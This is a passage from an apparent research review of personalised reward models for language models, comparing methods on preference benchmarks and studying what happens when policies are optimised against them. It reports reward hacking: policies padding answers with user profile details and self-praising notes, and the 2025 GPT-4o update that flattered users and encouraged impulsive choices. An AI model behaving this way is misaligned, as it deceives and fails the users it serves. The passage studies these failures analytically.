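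A fourth kind of test uses people's own writing. One of the LaMP benchmarks pairs researchers' abstracts with the titles they gave their papers. Rezk and colleagues turned it into a set of preference pairs called Pref-LaMP, in which the chosen answer is the author's real title and the rejected one is the title of a similar paper. The rejected title will usually fit the abstract worse, so a reward model can do well on these pairs without any information about the user.

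The table also includes the three datasets that Dong and colleagues used. They measured disagreement directly. In their version of PersonalLLM, eight reward models stand in for eight users.

| Test data | Users | How much they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | Simulated, with one of two rules | Varies by version; pooled models score 50% to about 62% |
| P-SOUPS | Six simulated users with opposed preferences | At least 30% dissent from the majority on 98% of pairs |
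| PersonalLLM | Eight reward models | At least 30% dissent on 16% of pairs, and one user usually opposes the majority |
| Reddit summaries | Five human annotators | At least 30% dissent on 27% of pairs |
| PRISM | About 1,500 people | Unknown, because people judged different pairs |
| Pref-LaMP | Researchers | Unknown, for the same reason |

### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, mostly built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The table shows average pairwise accuracy with their largest training sets of 35,000 to 100,000 choices.

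| Method | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf reward model | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Pooled model | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| User's ID in the prompt | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| Separate model for each user | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| Shared model with a vector for each user | 88% | 68% | 86% |
| VPL | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| GPO | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| Three retrieved past choices in the prompt | 51% | 49% | 48% |

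The shared model with user vectors was the most accurate on all three datasets, beating a separate model for each user by up to six points. It trains on every choice twice, once with that user's vector and once with a generic vector, so it can learn common tastes from everybody and needs the user's own choices only to learn how their tastes differ.

How much this improves on a pooled model depends on the users. The gain was 37 points on P-SOUPS and 14 on PersonalLLM, but 4 on the summaries, the one dataset with human choices. On the summaries, a separate model for each annotator did slightly worse than the pooled model. Better predictions of what most annotators wanted would have helped the pooled model far more than knowing which annotator was choosing. It matched 64% of the annotators' choices, while the majority's choice matched 81% to 87%, partly because each annotator's own vote counts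 towards the majority.

Average accuracy can hide how well a model does for someone with unusual tastes. One of the eight PersonalLLM users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model's accuracy for this user was 35%, compared with 71% for a separate model and 57% for the shared model with user vectors. GPO reached 81% for this user but only 46% and 49% for two others. VPL matched the pooled model's accuracy to the nearest percentage point for all eight users, as it would if its encoder gave every user the same vector.

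Dong and colleagues tested new users from PersonalLLM, with 30, 100 or 300 choices from each. GPO scored 83% with 30 choices and 85% with 100, matching a separate model trained on a user's full data. Fine-tuning the pooled model on the new user's choices gave 71% to 73%, slightly worse than the 74% it scored without fine-tuning. Using the model of the most similar existing user gave 73% to 75%. However, PersonalLLM's users are simulated and never contradict themselves. On the summaries, GPO was less accurate than the pooled model even for annotators it had trained on.

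Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax", a loss of general ability. They took a reward model that did well on RewardBench, a standard test of how reward models judge chat, safety and reasoning, and fine-tuned it separately for each user. Fine-tuning on P-SOUPS lowered its RewardBench accuracy from 92% to 82% on safety, from 84% to 77% on reasoning and from 96% to 76% on ordinary chat. Fine-tuning on the summaries hardly changed its accuracy.

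Their own results suggest that the damage comes from training on these datasets, not from personalisation. Fine-tuning one pooled model on the P-SOUPS data lowered the same three scores further, to 70%, 58% and 65%, and the pooled model also lost more on PersonalLLM. Pooling may make the damage worse because the model has to fit labels that contradict each other.

### Few choices and new users

Dong and colleagues' smallest training set had 1,000 choices, an average of at least 125 per user even if it covered all eight PersonalLLM users together. Most PRISM users supplied far fewer. Rezk and colleagues tested personalised reward models with such limited data per user. For PRISM, they trained the shared parameters on 1,232 users with about 22 choices each, then adapted the models to 139 new users with about 14 choices each, including choices reserved for testing.

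They also used a version of the Reddit summaries in which each user prefers one of two opposed styles. It had 10 training users with about 2,100 choices each and 31 new users with 100 each. The reward models were small, with 135 million parameters for the summaries and 500 million for the other datasets. The table shows pairwise accuracy for new users.

| Method | Summaries | PRISM, one pair per user | PRISM, all test pairs | Pref-LaMP |
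|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 73.7% | 77.9% | 64.5% | 85.0% |
| PAL | 87.0% | 70.7% | 62.5% | 53.8% |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 66.0% | 56.5% | 65.6% |
| LoRe, alternating training | not tested | 67.2% | 60.3% | 85.0% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 74.3% | 62.7% | 51.5% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 68.4% | 60.3% | 43.6% |
| Small network for each user | 76.8% | 52.8% | 49.7% | 65.3% |

PAL and LoRe clearly beat the pooled model on the summaries, by 13 and 9 points respectively. The set-up suited both methods, since Rezk and colleagues gave them two underlying dimensions and the users had two opposed tastes. Nobody knows the right number of dimensions for PRISM, where the researchers used 8 for most methods.

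On PRISM, the pooled model beat every personalised method. The main comparison, 77.9% against 74.3% for PReF, is weak evidence because it tests only one pair per user, so the gap amounts to about five people. On all the test pairs, the pooled model still came first, but by only 1.8 points. Technical choices mattered more than personalisation. A second pooled model, which averaged its scores over all the words of an answer instead of taking one score at the end, reached only 59.2%, and four of the personalised methods beat it.

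### From ranking answers to writing them

A developer usually wants a reward model in order to get better answers, and Rezk and colleagues argue that pairwise accuracy is a poor guide to that. Training a separate policy for every user costs too much, so they used reward-guided decoding, in which one shared policy writes the answer and the reward model influences each word. At each step, the system takes the policy's most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and picks the token v with the highest value of

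log π(v | x, text so far) + λ r(v | x, text so far)

where π is the policy, r the user's reward model and λ the strength of the guidance.

The combined system's score for an answer is the sum of these values over the whole answer. Policy accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Suppose the chosen answer's log-probabilities add up to −32 and its rewards to 5, while the rejected answer has −28 and 3. With λ = 1 the scores are −27 and −25, so the system ranks the pair wrongly, although the reward model alone ranks it correctly. With λ = 3 the scores are −17 and −19, so the system ranks the pair correctly. The combined system also requires the reward model to score unfinished text, which most reward models never see in training.

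On the summaries, LoRe's accuracy was 82.6% as a reward model alone and 81.0% when it guided a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. The pooled model fell from 73.7% to 60.3%, and the small networks for each user fell from 76.8% to 55.1%. The unguided policy ranked 64.6% of the pairs correctly, so guidance by any method other than LoRe made the ranking worse. PAL, the most accurate reward model, couldn't guide decoding. On PRISM, VPL and the pooled model had about the same policy accuracy (64% to 66%), although VPL's pairwise accuracy had been 9.5 points lower.

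Rezk and colleagues measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, which is the share of method pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the summaries, tau ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the policy's size. At 0.08, the measures put about 54% of pairs in the same order, barely more than chance. But only eight methods had both measures, and unrelated rankings of eight items give a tau beyond ±0.3 more than a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore estimates the correlation only roughly, though it shows that the order can change a great deal, as it did for the networks fitted to each user.

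Ranking existing answers is different from writing good ones. Pref-LaMP includes the titles that authors wrote themselves, so Rezk and colleagues could compare generated titles with them. The table shows ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in individual words on a scale from 0 to 100, for policies of four sizes.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
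| Guided by the pooled model | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Guided by LoRe | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Guided by VPL | 31.0 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| Random past examples in the prompt | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Retrieved past examples in the prompt | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

LoRe's pairwise accuracy on these data was 19 points below the pooled model's, but titles generated with its guidance were as close to the real ones as those guided by the pooled model, at every policy size. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, the simplest method, putting the user's most relevant past examples in the prompt with no reward model, scored highest, about three points above any reward-guided method. Smaller policies made less use of the examples and did better with reward guidance.

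This result gives developers with a capable policy a good reason to try examples first. It is weaker evidence that the examples helped by revealing personal taste, because they also show the policy what an academic title looks like, and the retrieved ones supply vocabulary from the author's field. Titles by other researchers on the same subject might have helped as much, but the study didn't test this.

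The guided titles looked much better when the reward models themselves scored them. Rezk and colleagues had each reward model compare the titles it had guided with the unguided policy's. The pooled model scored the guided title higher in 99.9% of cases, and LoRe with alternating training did so in 96% to 97%, even though the latter had lowered ROUGE-1 by more than four points with the largest policy. This comparison can't reveal a reward model's errors, because decoding has already searched for text that the model scores highly.

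Ma and colleagues are more optimistic. They used reward models to steer policies with Best-of-N and reinforcement learning, and call accuracy on Personalized RewardBench a faithful predictor of the results. The rank correlations were 0.26 and 0.37, higher than for the older benchmarks they tested but still low. Both values are consistent with a ranking of six models, which would be too few for either correlation to differ reliably from zero.

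### Small models, altered methods and few choices

The reward models in Rezk and colleagues' PRISM experiment may have been too small to pick up individual tastes, but larger ones haven't solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained GPO, VPL and PAL on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and tested them on Ryan and colleagues' contested PRISM pairs. The three methods scored 57% to 58% with the smaller model and 58% to 60% with the larger, compared with 63% for a pooled model of either size. The comparison may favour the pooled model, because that model was trained on the unfiltered data. Raj's pooled model also improved with size, reaching 64.0% on new PRISM users with 7 billion parameters, about three points more than with half a billion.

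Rezk and colleagues also changed some of the methods. The original PReF compares two complete answers, but decoding requires scoring one answer at a time, so they rewrote it to do that. Their version of LoRe left out a term that keeps the model close to an existing reward model, because they didn't start from one. The original methods might do better.

But the original results on PRISM are hard to rely on. PReF needs many users to judge the same pairs, so its developers had GPT-4o-mini simulate the choices of PRISM users, with 50 for each pair. This produced about 90,000 choices, compared with some 27,000 real ones. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) identified a formatting error in LoRe's published code. The code passed chosen answers to the model as plain text but rejected answers as a programming-language list, with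 brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the chosen answer by its punctuation. Correcting the error lowered accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from.

That leaves the small number of choices per user. Eldagla and colleagues designed a low-rank model that helps to test this explanation. It gives user u the weights

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

where w̄ is common to everyone and δ_u is personal. After training, they set every δ_u to zero and measured how much accuracy the personal part had contributed. The model used fixed vectors from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model.

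They found no reliable contribution from the personal part of the model on PRISM or on Community Alignment, a larger dataset of choices by people in five countries. The Community Alignment users in the main experiment had a median of 225 pairs each, about ten times as many as in PRISM. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and even the 37 users with at least 250 pairs didn't benefit from it. For 60 new users, the common weights alone had an accuracy of 66.6%. Adapting to five of a user's choices lowered this to 65.4%, and adapting to 50 gave 66.1%.

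Eldagla and colleagues added artificial personal tastes to the data to check whether their model could find them, since a model that can't would give the same result. They altered the vectors of the PRISM answers so that two groups of users had opposite preferences along one direction. With 15 choices per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. PRISM users therefore supply enough choices to reveal a strong, simple difference in taste, if the reward model's vectors represent it. The model could still have missed weaker or more complicated tastes. The vectors may also lack information that distinguishes one user from another, since they come from a pooled reward model whose training would do little to preserve it.

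On Community Alignment, the common weights alone raised accuracy about three points above that of the original Skywork model. This gain comes from learning what the whole group prefers, so a study that compares a personalised model only with an off-the-shelf reward model would wrongly attribute it to personalisation.

### Have other methods beaten the pooled model on PRISM?

With several methods, a reward model fitted to one person has beaten one fitted to everybody, though by small margins and in tests run by the methods' developers. The rows below use different subsets of PRISM, so scores can be compared only within a row.

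| Comparison | Pooled model | Personalised model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezk and colleagues, new users | 64.5% | 62.7% (PReF) | −1.8 |
| Cai and colleagues | 64.4% | 65.3% (MRM) | +0.9 |
| Nam and colleagues, known users | 59.8% | 62.9% (PLUS) | +3.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 8B | 63.3% | 65.3% (P-GenRM) | +2.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 70B | 63.4% | 66.2% (P-GenRM) | +2.8 |

PLUS has the largest lead, but only for users it was trained on. P-GenRM is the best candidate because it works for new users and its lead is about two and a half times the standard error at both sizes.

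However, P-GenRM differs from the pooled model in more than its access to the user's history. Its written reasoning and extra training could both raise accuracy without personalisation. Zhang and colleagues' ablation study removed training stages and rewards one by one, but not the history. Once trained, P-GenRM does much worse with fewer than three past choices, but this may be because it was trained to use three, and it might have performed well without them if trained that way. The study doesn't compare P-GenRM with a pooled generative reward model given the same training but no history, which would show how much the history helps.

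## What happens when a policy is optimised against a personalised reward?

A personalised reward model can be slightly more accurate than a pooled one on preference pairs and still lead to worse answers, because optimisation magnifies errors that hardly affect ranking. Suppose a reward model has learned that a user values accuracy and brevity, but adds 0.2 to the score each time an answer mentions the user's job. The two answers in an ordinary preference pair might differ by one mention. That moves a 50% prediction to only 55%, so the error barely affects pairwise accuracy. But a policy trained against this score can learn to mention the job ten times. This adds 2.0, which would move a 50% prediction to 88%, even though the repetition makes the answer worse for the user.

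Best-of-N can cause the same problem without any training. Suppose the candidates' true value to the user and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The errors average zero across all candidates, but the top-scoring candidate's error tends to be positive, because overrating a candidate makes it more likely to be chosen. With 30 candidates, the top one scores about 2.28 above the mean, of which 1.83 is true value. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 instead, the top score rises to 2.89 above the mean, but the true value falls to 1.44 above it. A developer who looked only at the scores would think the less accurate model was doing better.

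The reward model is likely to make large errors about an individual user, because it has few of that user's choices to learn from. Cai and colleagues warn for this reason that personalisation can make reward hacking worse. Optimisation also leads the policy to write answers unlike any that people compared. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* explains that a good fit to the original answers doesn't guarantee that the reward model will score these new answers accurately.

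### Choosing from more candidates

Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, measured how much a user gains when a reward model has more candidates to choose from. The five tasks were writing news headlines, titles of academic papers, abstracts, product reviews and posts on a topic. For each request, a 4-billion-parameter policy used examples of the user's earlier writing to produce 30 candidates. They treated each candidate's ROUGE overlap with what the user had actually written as its true value.

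A perfect selector, which always picks the candidate with the highest true value, sets the upper limit. If the candidates' values have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and extreme values are rare, the expected value of the best of N is at most

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The measured results closely followed a curve of this shape. The gain rises slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 5 candidates to 30 increases it by 45%, and going from 30 to 900 increases it by another 41%. Even so, perfect selection from 5 to 10 candidates was enough to beat a policy fine-tuned for each user. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. Perfect selection kept improving as they added candidates, while selection with the best of four general reward models levelled off almost immediately.

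Zhang and He then replaced the perfect selector with two kinds of trained reward model, a pooled one and a separate one for each user. Both learned to predict the overlap scores of candidates written by the same policy. Roughly speaking, a reward model whose scores have a correlation of ρ with true value achieves a fraction ρ of the perfect selector's gain. (In the example above, the correlations are 0.89 and 0.71.) The trained models lost much of the possible gain in two ways:

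- **User-level collapse:** the correlation for a user is below 0.1, typically because the model gives nearly the same score to everything written for that user. With a separate model for each user, this happened to 25% of users on product reviews. With the pooled model, it happened to none of them.
- **Query-level hacking:** among the candidates for one request, the scores run against true value. This happened on 46% of title requests with the pooled model and 37% with the separate models.

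"Hacking" is a strong word for the second failure, because the policy hasn't learned to exploit anything. Uninformative scores would also correlate negatively with true value on about half of all requests by chance. But the pooled model's negative correlations on titles averaged −0.26, compared with about −0.15 for random scores on 30 independent candidates, so some probably weren't due to chance. The harm can be substantial. When the policy wrote headlines using both a description of the user's style and past examples, the candidate that the pooled model scored highest out of 30 had an overlap of 0.316, compared with 0.376 for a random pick.

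Zhang and He combine the two failures in one formula for the expected value of the selected answer:

U(N) ≈ μ + (1 − a) × [(1 − q)ρ₊ − q|ρ₋|] × kσ√(ln N)

Here a is the share of users with collapse, and q is the share of the remaining users' requests that are hacked, meaning that the scores correlate negatively with true value. ρ₋ is the average correlation on the hacked requests, ρ₊ is the average on those users' other requests, and k is a constant fitted to the perfect selector's results.

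Suppose a is 0.25, q is 0.37, ρ₊ is 0.6 and ρ₋ is −0.3. The bracket is 0.63 × 0.6 − 0.37 × 0.3, or 0.267. Multiplying by 0.75 for the users without collapse gives an effective correlation of 0.20, so the reward model achieves a fifth of the possible gain. Eliminating collapse would raise the correlation to 0.27, and eliminating hacking instead would raise it to 0.45. Adding candidates is much less effective than either fix. If the formula held for any N, this reward model would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ candidates to match a perfect selector with five.

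The table shows effective correlations calculated this way from the rates and correlations Zhang and He measured. The last column is for their own method.

| Task | Pooled model | Separate model for each user | Separate models that also predict variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Academic titles | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Abstracts | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Posts | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
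| Product reviews | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

Zhang and He describe a trade-off in which separate models capture individual taste, unlike pooled models, but fail more often. This trade-off appears in posts and product reviews, but not in the other three tasks. Averaged over all five, the separate models had slightly more collapse than the pooled model (15% against 11%) but less hacking (25% against 31%).

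The formula's predictions differed from the measured overlap by 2.9% on average and 8.8% at worst. These errors are less impressive than they look, because a single candidate already has most of the overlap. In one set-up, even perfect selection from 30 candidates improved abstracts by only 12%. The predictions also use correlations measured on the same requests, so they show that the formula describes the failures well, but not that it can forecast results for new users.

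The formula also can't reproduce the rise and later fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues found with pooled rewards, because its effective correlation doesn't depend on N and so its curve can't change direction. Zhang and He acknowledge that correlations tend to be lower among the top-scoring candidates, which matter more as N grows. Their experiments used at most 30 candidates, while Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000, so they were also much less able to reveal a downturn.

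### Predicting uncertainty

Zhang and He's remedy is a reward model for each user that predicts two numbers for every candidate, an expected value m and a variance s². If the candidate's true value is y, the loss is

½ log s² + (y − m)² / (2s²)

A wrong value of m is penalised less when the model predicts a large variance, but the first term penalises predicting a large variance for every example. The variance also controls how strongly each example changes m, because the gradient is (m − y)/s². For an error of 0.1, the gradient is 10 if the variance is 0.01 and 2.5 if it is 0.04. The model can therefore give less weight to examples it can't predict, instead of memorising accidental patterns or giving every candidate the user's average score.

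This eliminated collapse on all five tasks and reduced the average hacking rate from 25% to 6%. On headlines, the selected candidate's overlap rose from 0.139 to 0.179, compared with about 0.13 for a random pick and 0.230 for perfect selection. Predicting the variance accounted for less than half of that improvement, raising the overlap to 0.156. The rest came from an extra loss that trains the model to separate the best candidates, but this loss had no benefit without the variance prediction. The model uses only m to choose an answer. Penalising candidates with a high predicted variance didn't help.

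The method needs a lot of data from each user. Zhang and He chose the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories for each task. When they trained on half of each user's headline data, the overlap with 30 candidates fell from 0.179 to 0.141. With a tenth of the data, it was 0.130, slightly below the 0.134 that the same models achieved with five candidates. The small drop between five and 30 candidates is within the noise, but it would be expected if a reward model trained on too little data does worse with more candidates.

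A larger uncertainty is that overlap may not measure what users want. Zhang and He repeated the headline comparison with a measure of similarity in meaning, and the methods ranked in nearly the same order. But this measure also compares each candidate with what the user wrote, so it doesn't test whether the user would have preferred the selected headline. A strong language-model judge that had read the user's history gave scores almost unrelated to overlap (correlation 0.10). When the user's real headline was mixed in with the candidates, the judge ranked it only slightly better than chance. The judge was therefore poor at recognising the user's style, but users may care about something else when they read a chatbot's answer.

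Correlations with human ratings, a more direct test, are also modest. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained reward models reached a rank correlation of about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalised answers.

### When the policy learns what suits everyone

Reinforcement learning can also make a policy less personal than the reward model that trains it. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this in language models that recommend products. A separate recommendation model scored how well each product suited a user's purchase history, and a half-billion-parameter policy learned from those scores.

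The main measure was the number of different products that the policy put first for at least one user. Among 15,750 users of Amazon's beauty section, this number fell from 1,317 before reinforcement learning to 837 afterwards. For sports products, it fell from 840 to 169. The overall hit rate, the share of users whose real next purchase was in the policy's top ten, fell only from 8.5% to 8.4% for beauty products. But across the study's four set-ups, the hit rate for users whose next purchase was a moderately popular product fell by between about 9% and 56%, a loss for people with less common tastes that the overall average didn't show.

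To find the cause, Li and colleagues split each score into two parts:

r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

where m(i) is product i's average score over 4,000 purchase histories and ε(u, i) is the amount by which user u's score differs from that average. In the earlier split into g, b and h, the average corresponds to g and the difference to b plus h. They then trained policies on each part separately. With only the average, the policy put just 32 different beauty products first. With only the difference, it put 1,830 products first.

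The average therefore contributes to the loss of variety, though the experiment doesn't show how much of the original drop it caused. Reinforcement learning alone isn't enough to cause the drop, since random rewards left the number of products almost unchanged. Making the penalty for drifting from the starting policy ten times larger made little difference.

When the recommendation model ranked the products itself, it put 3,407 different beauty products first, so a policy that fully maximised the score would have made more varied recommendations. The policy's lack of variety therefore isn't reward hacking in the usual sense of finding answers that the reward model overrates. The policy probably learned the easiest part of the reward. Recommending a product with a high average score earns a good reward for almost every user, so training on different users pushes the shared weights in the same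 direction. To learn each user's favourites, the policy must respond to details of their histories, and the updates for users with different tastes can conflict.

Subtracting the average from the reward restores variety, but it doesn't necessarily make the recommendations more accurate. For beauty products, the hit rate fell to 8.1%. For sports products, dividing the difference between the reward and the average by its typical size for each product raised the number of different products ranked first from 169 to 1,652. The hit rate rose from 4.2% to 4.6%, still below the policy's starting value of 4.7%. In two other set-ups, which gave each product its own token, the corrected rewards raised the hit rate slightly above its starting value.

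The same mechanism could affect chatbots, because their policies also share weights across users and can earn reward by writing answers that most people like. That would fit the result from *Rethinking Personalized Generation* in which swapping users' parameters made almost no difference. But the recommender experiments used small models and a fixed catalogue of fewer than 11,000 products. A developer can calculate each product's average score once and store it, whereas a chatbot's answers are new each time, so the developer would have to score every answer under many profiles to estimate its average.

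Removing the average would also be riskier for a chatbot. A product's average score mostly reflects broad appeal, but an answer's average score also reflects whether it is correct, clear and safe. If everyone valued the truth equally, a policy trained only on the difference between a user's score and the average would receive no more reward for a true answer than for a false one. A developer could instead reduce the weight of the average, or check for lost personalisation by having the policy answer the same prompt for many users before and after training. If the answers become more alike while the reward model still ranks them differently for different users, the policy is losing personalisation that the reward model could support.

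### Answers stuffed with profile details

A policy can also learn to give answers that look personal but are no more useful. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against a scalar reward model, giving the policy a user profile with each question. As the scores rose, the policy began to end its answers with a note that it had considered the user's background and preferences.

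One user asked for hotel restaurants with light meals and a high-tech atmosphere near a robotics exhibition in Shanghai. The policy addressed her by name, brought up her Tesla, and compared a restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of the servo motors she studies. It also added a note praising its own personalisation. An answer revised with feedback left all this out and recommended two restaurants close to the exhibition, with details of the food and advice on when to book.

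Pairwise accuracy gave little warning of this. On PersonaFeedback, the benchmark of invented personas described earlier, a 14-billion-parameter scalar reward model scored 78.7%, and a generative one of the same size scored 80.6%. The policies trained with the two kinds of reward model differed much more:

| Training method | Win rate against GPT-4o, adjusted for length | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
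| Scalar reward model | 51.8% | 995 tokens |
| Generative reward model | 59.5% | 409 tokens |
| Generative reward model with revised answers | 64.1% | 447 tokens |

GPT-4.1 judged the answers and agreed with three human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The win rates come from only 300 questions, so the eight-point gap between the first two rows is uncertain, but the difference in length is too large to be noise.

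The generative reward model scores helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness separately and writes a critique. In the third method, the policy uses the critique to revise its answer and then learns from both versions. Adding a random selection of revised answers worked better than adding the highest-scoring ones, with a win rate of 64.1% against 59.4% at the best setting for each. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training benefits from including weaker answers as well as strong ones.

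They conclude that generative reward models resist reward hacking better than scalar ones. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the generative model's instructions listed the tricks to penalise. It was told to deduct points for self-praising notes, irrelevant personal details and forced metaphors, and for every 100 tokens beyond a recommended length of 300 to 400. The trained policy's answers averaged 409 tokens, close to that limit. The experiment shows that a developer can stop a known form of profile stuffing by describing it to the reward model, but not how the model would handle a trick that nobody had thought of.

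Profile stuffing is hard to detect with a test that only removes the profile or replaces it with another user's. A reward model that counts profile details would pass either test, since it would prefer the answer about servo motors for the robotics engineer and one about lesson plans for a teacher. A better test would compare two answers for the same user, one that mentions the profile often and one that follows it without saying so. For the Shanghai question, the second answer might never mention the user's job but still recommend somewhere within walking distance of the exhibition.

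### Does benchmark accuracy predict the policy?

Training a policy with every available reward model is expensive, so developers want a benchmark that helps them choose one. To test whether Personalized RewardBench can serve this purpose, Ma and colleagues used each of six scalar reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a half-billion-parameter policy, and then to train that policy with reinforcement learning. A larger language model scored the resulting answers from 0 to 1 against each user's rubric. The untrained policy averaged 0.136.

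| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Score with Best-of-16 | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model gave the best results with both methods, but the least accurate one came second both times. The low rank correlations mentioned earlier, 0.26 for Best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, reflect this. Two unrelated rankings of six models would correlate at 0.26 or higher about a third of the time, and at 0.37 or higher about a quarter of the time.

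Ma and colleagues point out that they measured each model's accuracy on hundreds of pairs per subject area, so the accuracies are fairly precise, but the correlations are still based on a small number of models. Leaving out the smallest InternLM2 model would raise the correlations to 0.70 and 0.90, so one model determines whether the benchmark looks like a poor or a good predictor. There is no good reason to leave it out, though, since a developer would want to know that a reward model with 54% accuracy could train one of the best policies.

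The benchmark correlated more strongly with the results than either part of PersonalRewardBench, whose rank correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. But none of the six reward models received a user profile, either on the benchmark or while steering the policy. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a reward model that uses profiles well on a benchmark will also train a policy that uses them well. Rezk and colleagues tested personalised reward models and found that the models' accuracy poorly predicted the quality of the titles generated using them.

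Two of the policies ended up worse on average than before training. Ma and colleagues had set the penalty for drifting from the starting policy to zero, which left the policies free to exploit mistakes in the scores. The benchmark's answer pairs also came from Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model than the policy. A reward model can rank a strong model's answers well and a half-billion-parameter model's answers badly, or the reverse, which might explain the smallest InternLM2 model's results.

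### User feedback and sycophancy in ChatGPT

Chatbot users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which gives developers plenty of data on what users like. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on these clicks. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

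OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data, which had each looked beneficial alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and thought the new signal from the clicks had probably made the problem worse.

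Small errors in the feedback would be enough to make a policy flatter its users. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1.0 higher than a flattering one, while a reward based on users' clicks scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. If clicks have 10% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall by 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85. If they have 70%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.05, and reinforcement learning then makes flattery more common for as long as training continues.

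OpenAI's usual checks didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong. The trial measured clicks, side-by-side choices and how much people used the model, which is the same kind of evidence the reward relied on. This evidence could show that users liked the answers at the time, but not whether the answers were good for them.

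OpenAI also reported that a user's stored memories sometimes make sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increases it in general. Memory gives a policy more to agree with. For example, a chatbot that knows a user plans to leave their job and is annoyed at friends who advise against it can flatter that user far more precisely than one that knows nothing about them.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also argued that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users, and promised more ways to personalise ChatGPT. Letting people choose a personality or write their own instructions could reduce sycophancy, because a user can ask for blunt criticism. Fitting a reward model to each user's clicks could make it worse, because a pooled model learns how much people like agreement on average,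 while a personalised one could learn which users like it most and which of their opinions they want to hear confirmed.

The risk from personalised rewards is still a prediction, because OpenAI described users' feedback clicks in the GPT-4o update as one reward signal among several, not as a reward fitted to each person. The update is good evidence that immediate approval is a flawed target, even with feedback from a huge number of users. A personalised reward model trained on the same clicks would have the same flaw, and it would have much less data from each user to distinguish flattery they enjoy from advice they value.

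## How well does a profile predict what a person wants?

Even a reward model that made perfect use of a profile would get some choices wrong, because a profile doesn't fully determine what the person will pick. On Personalized RewardBench, judges given the user's true rubric chose the right answer almost every time. Judges given a profile usually match only 60% to 70% of real users' choices. The limits of the profiles may explain much of that gap.

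The best accuracy any model can reach depends on what it knows. Let p be the chance that the user picks answer A, given everything in the model's input. No model can do better than predict the likelier choice, so the highest possible accuracy is the average over all cases of

max(p, 1 − p)

Extra information can raise this average but can't lower it. The average stays below 100% because the profile leaves some information out, preferences change with the situation, and people's own choices are noisy.

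Suppose two answers are equally popular overall, and each person picks the one they prefer 90% of the time. Even a model with complete information about the person and the situation could then match only 90% of choices. Suppose also that the person's usual preference is reversed in 20% of situations, and the input doesn't show which ones. A model given the usual preference would match 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of choices. If the model has to infer that preference from a profile, and the profile points to the right one for only 70% of users, accuracy falls to 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.26, or about 60%. Together, these three moderate limits cut the lead over guessing from 50 percentage points to about 10.

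### Do people's preferences differ?

A profile can help only if people with different profiles want different things. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) looked for such differences among 115 Chatbot Arena users who had each voted on at least 25 pairs of answers. They ranked 20 language models using each user's own votes and compared each ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 when the rankings were computed with Elo ratings and only 0.04 when they were computed with the Bradley-Terry model.

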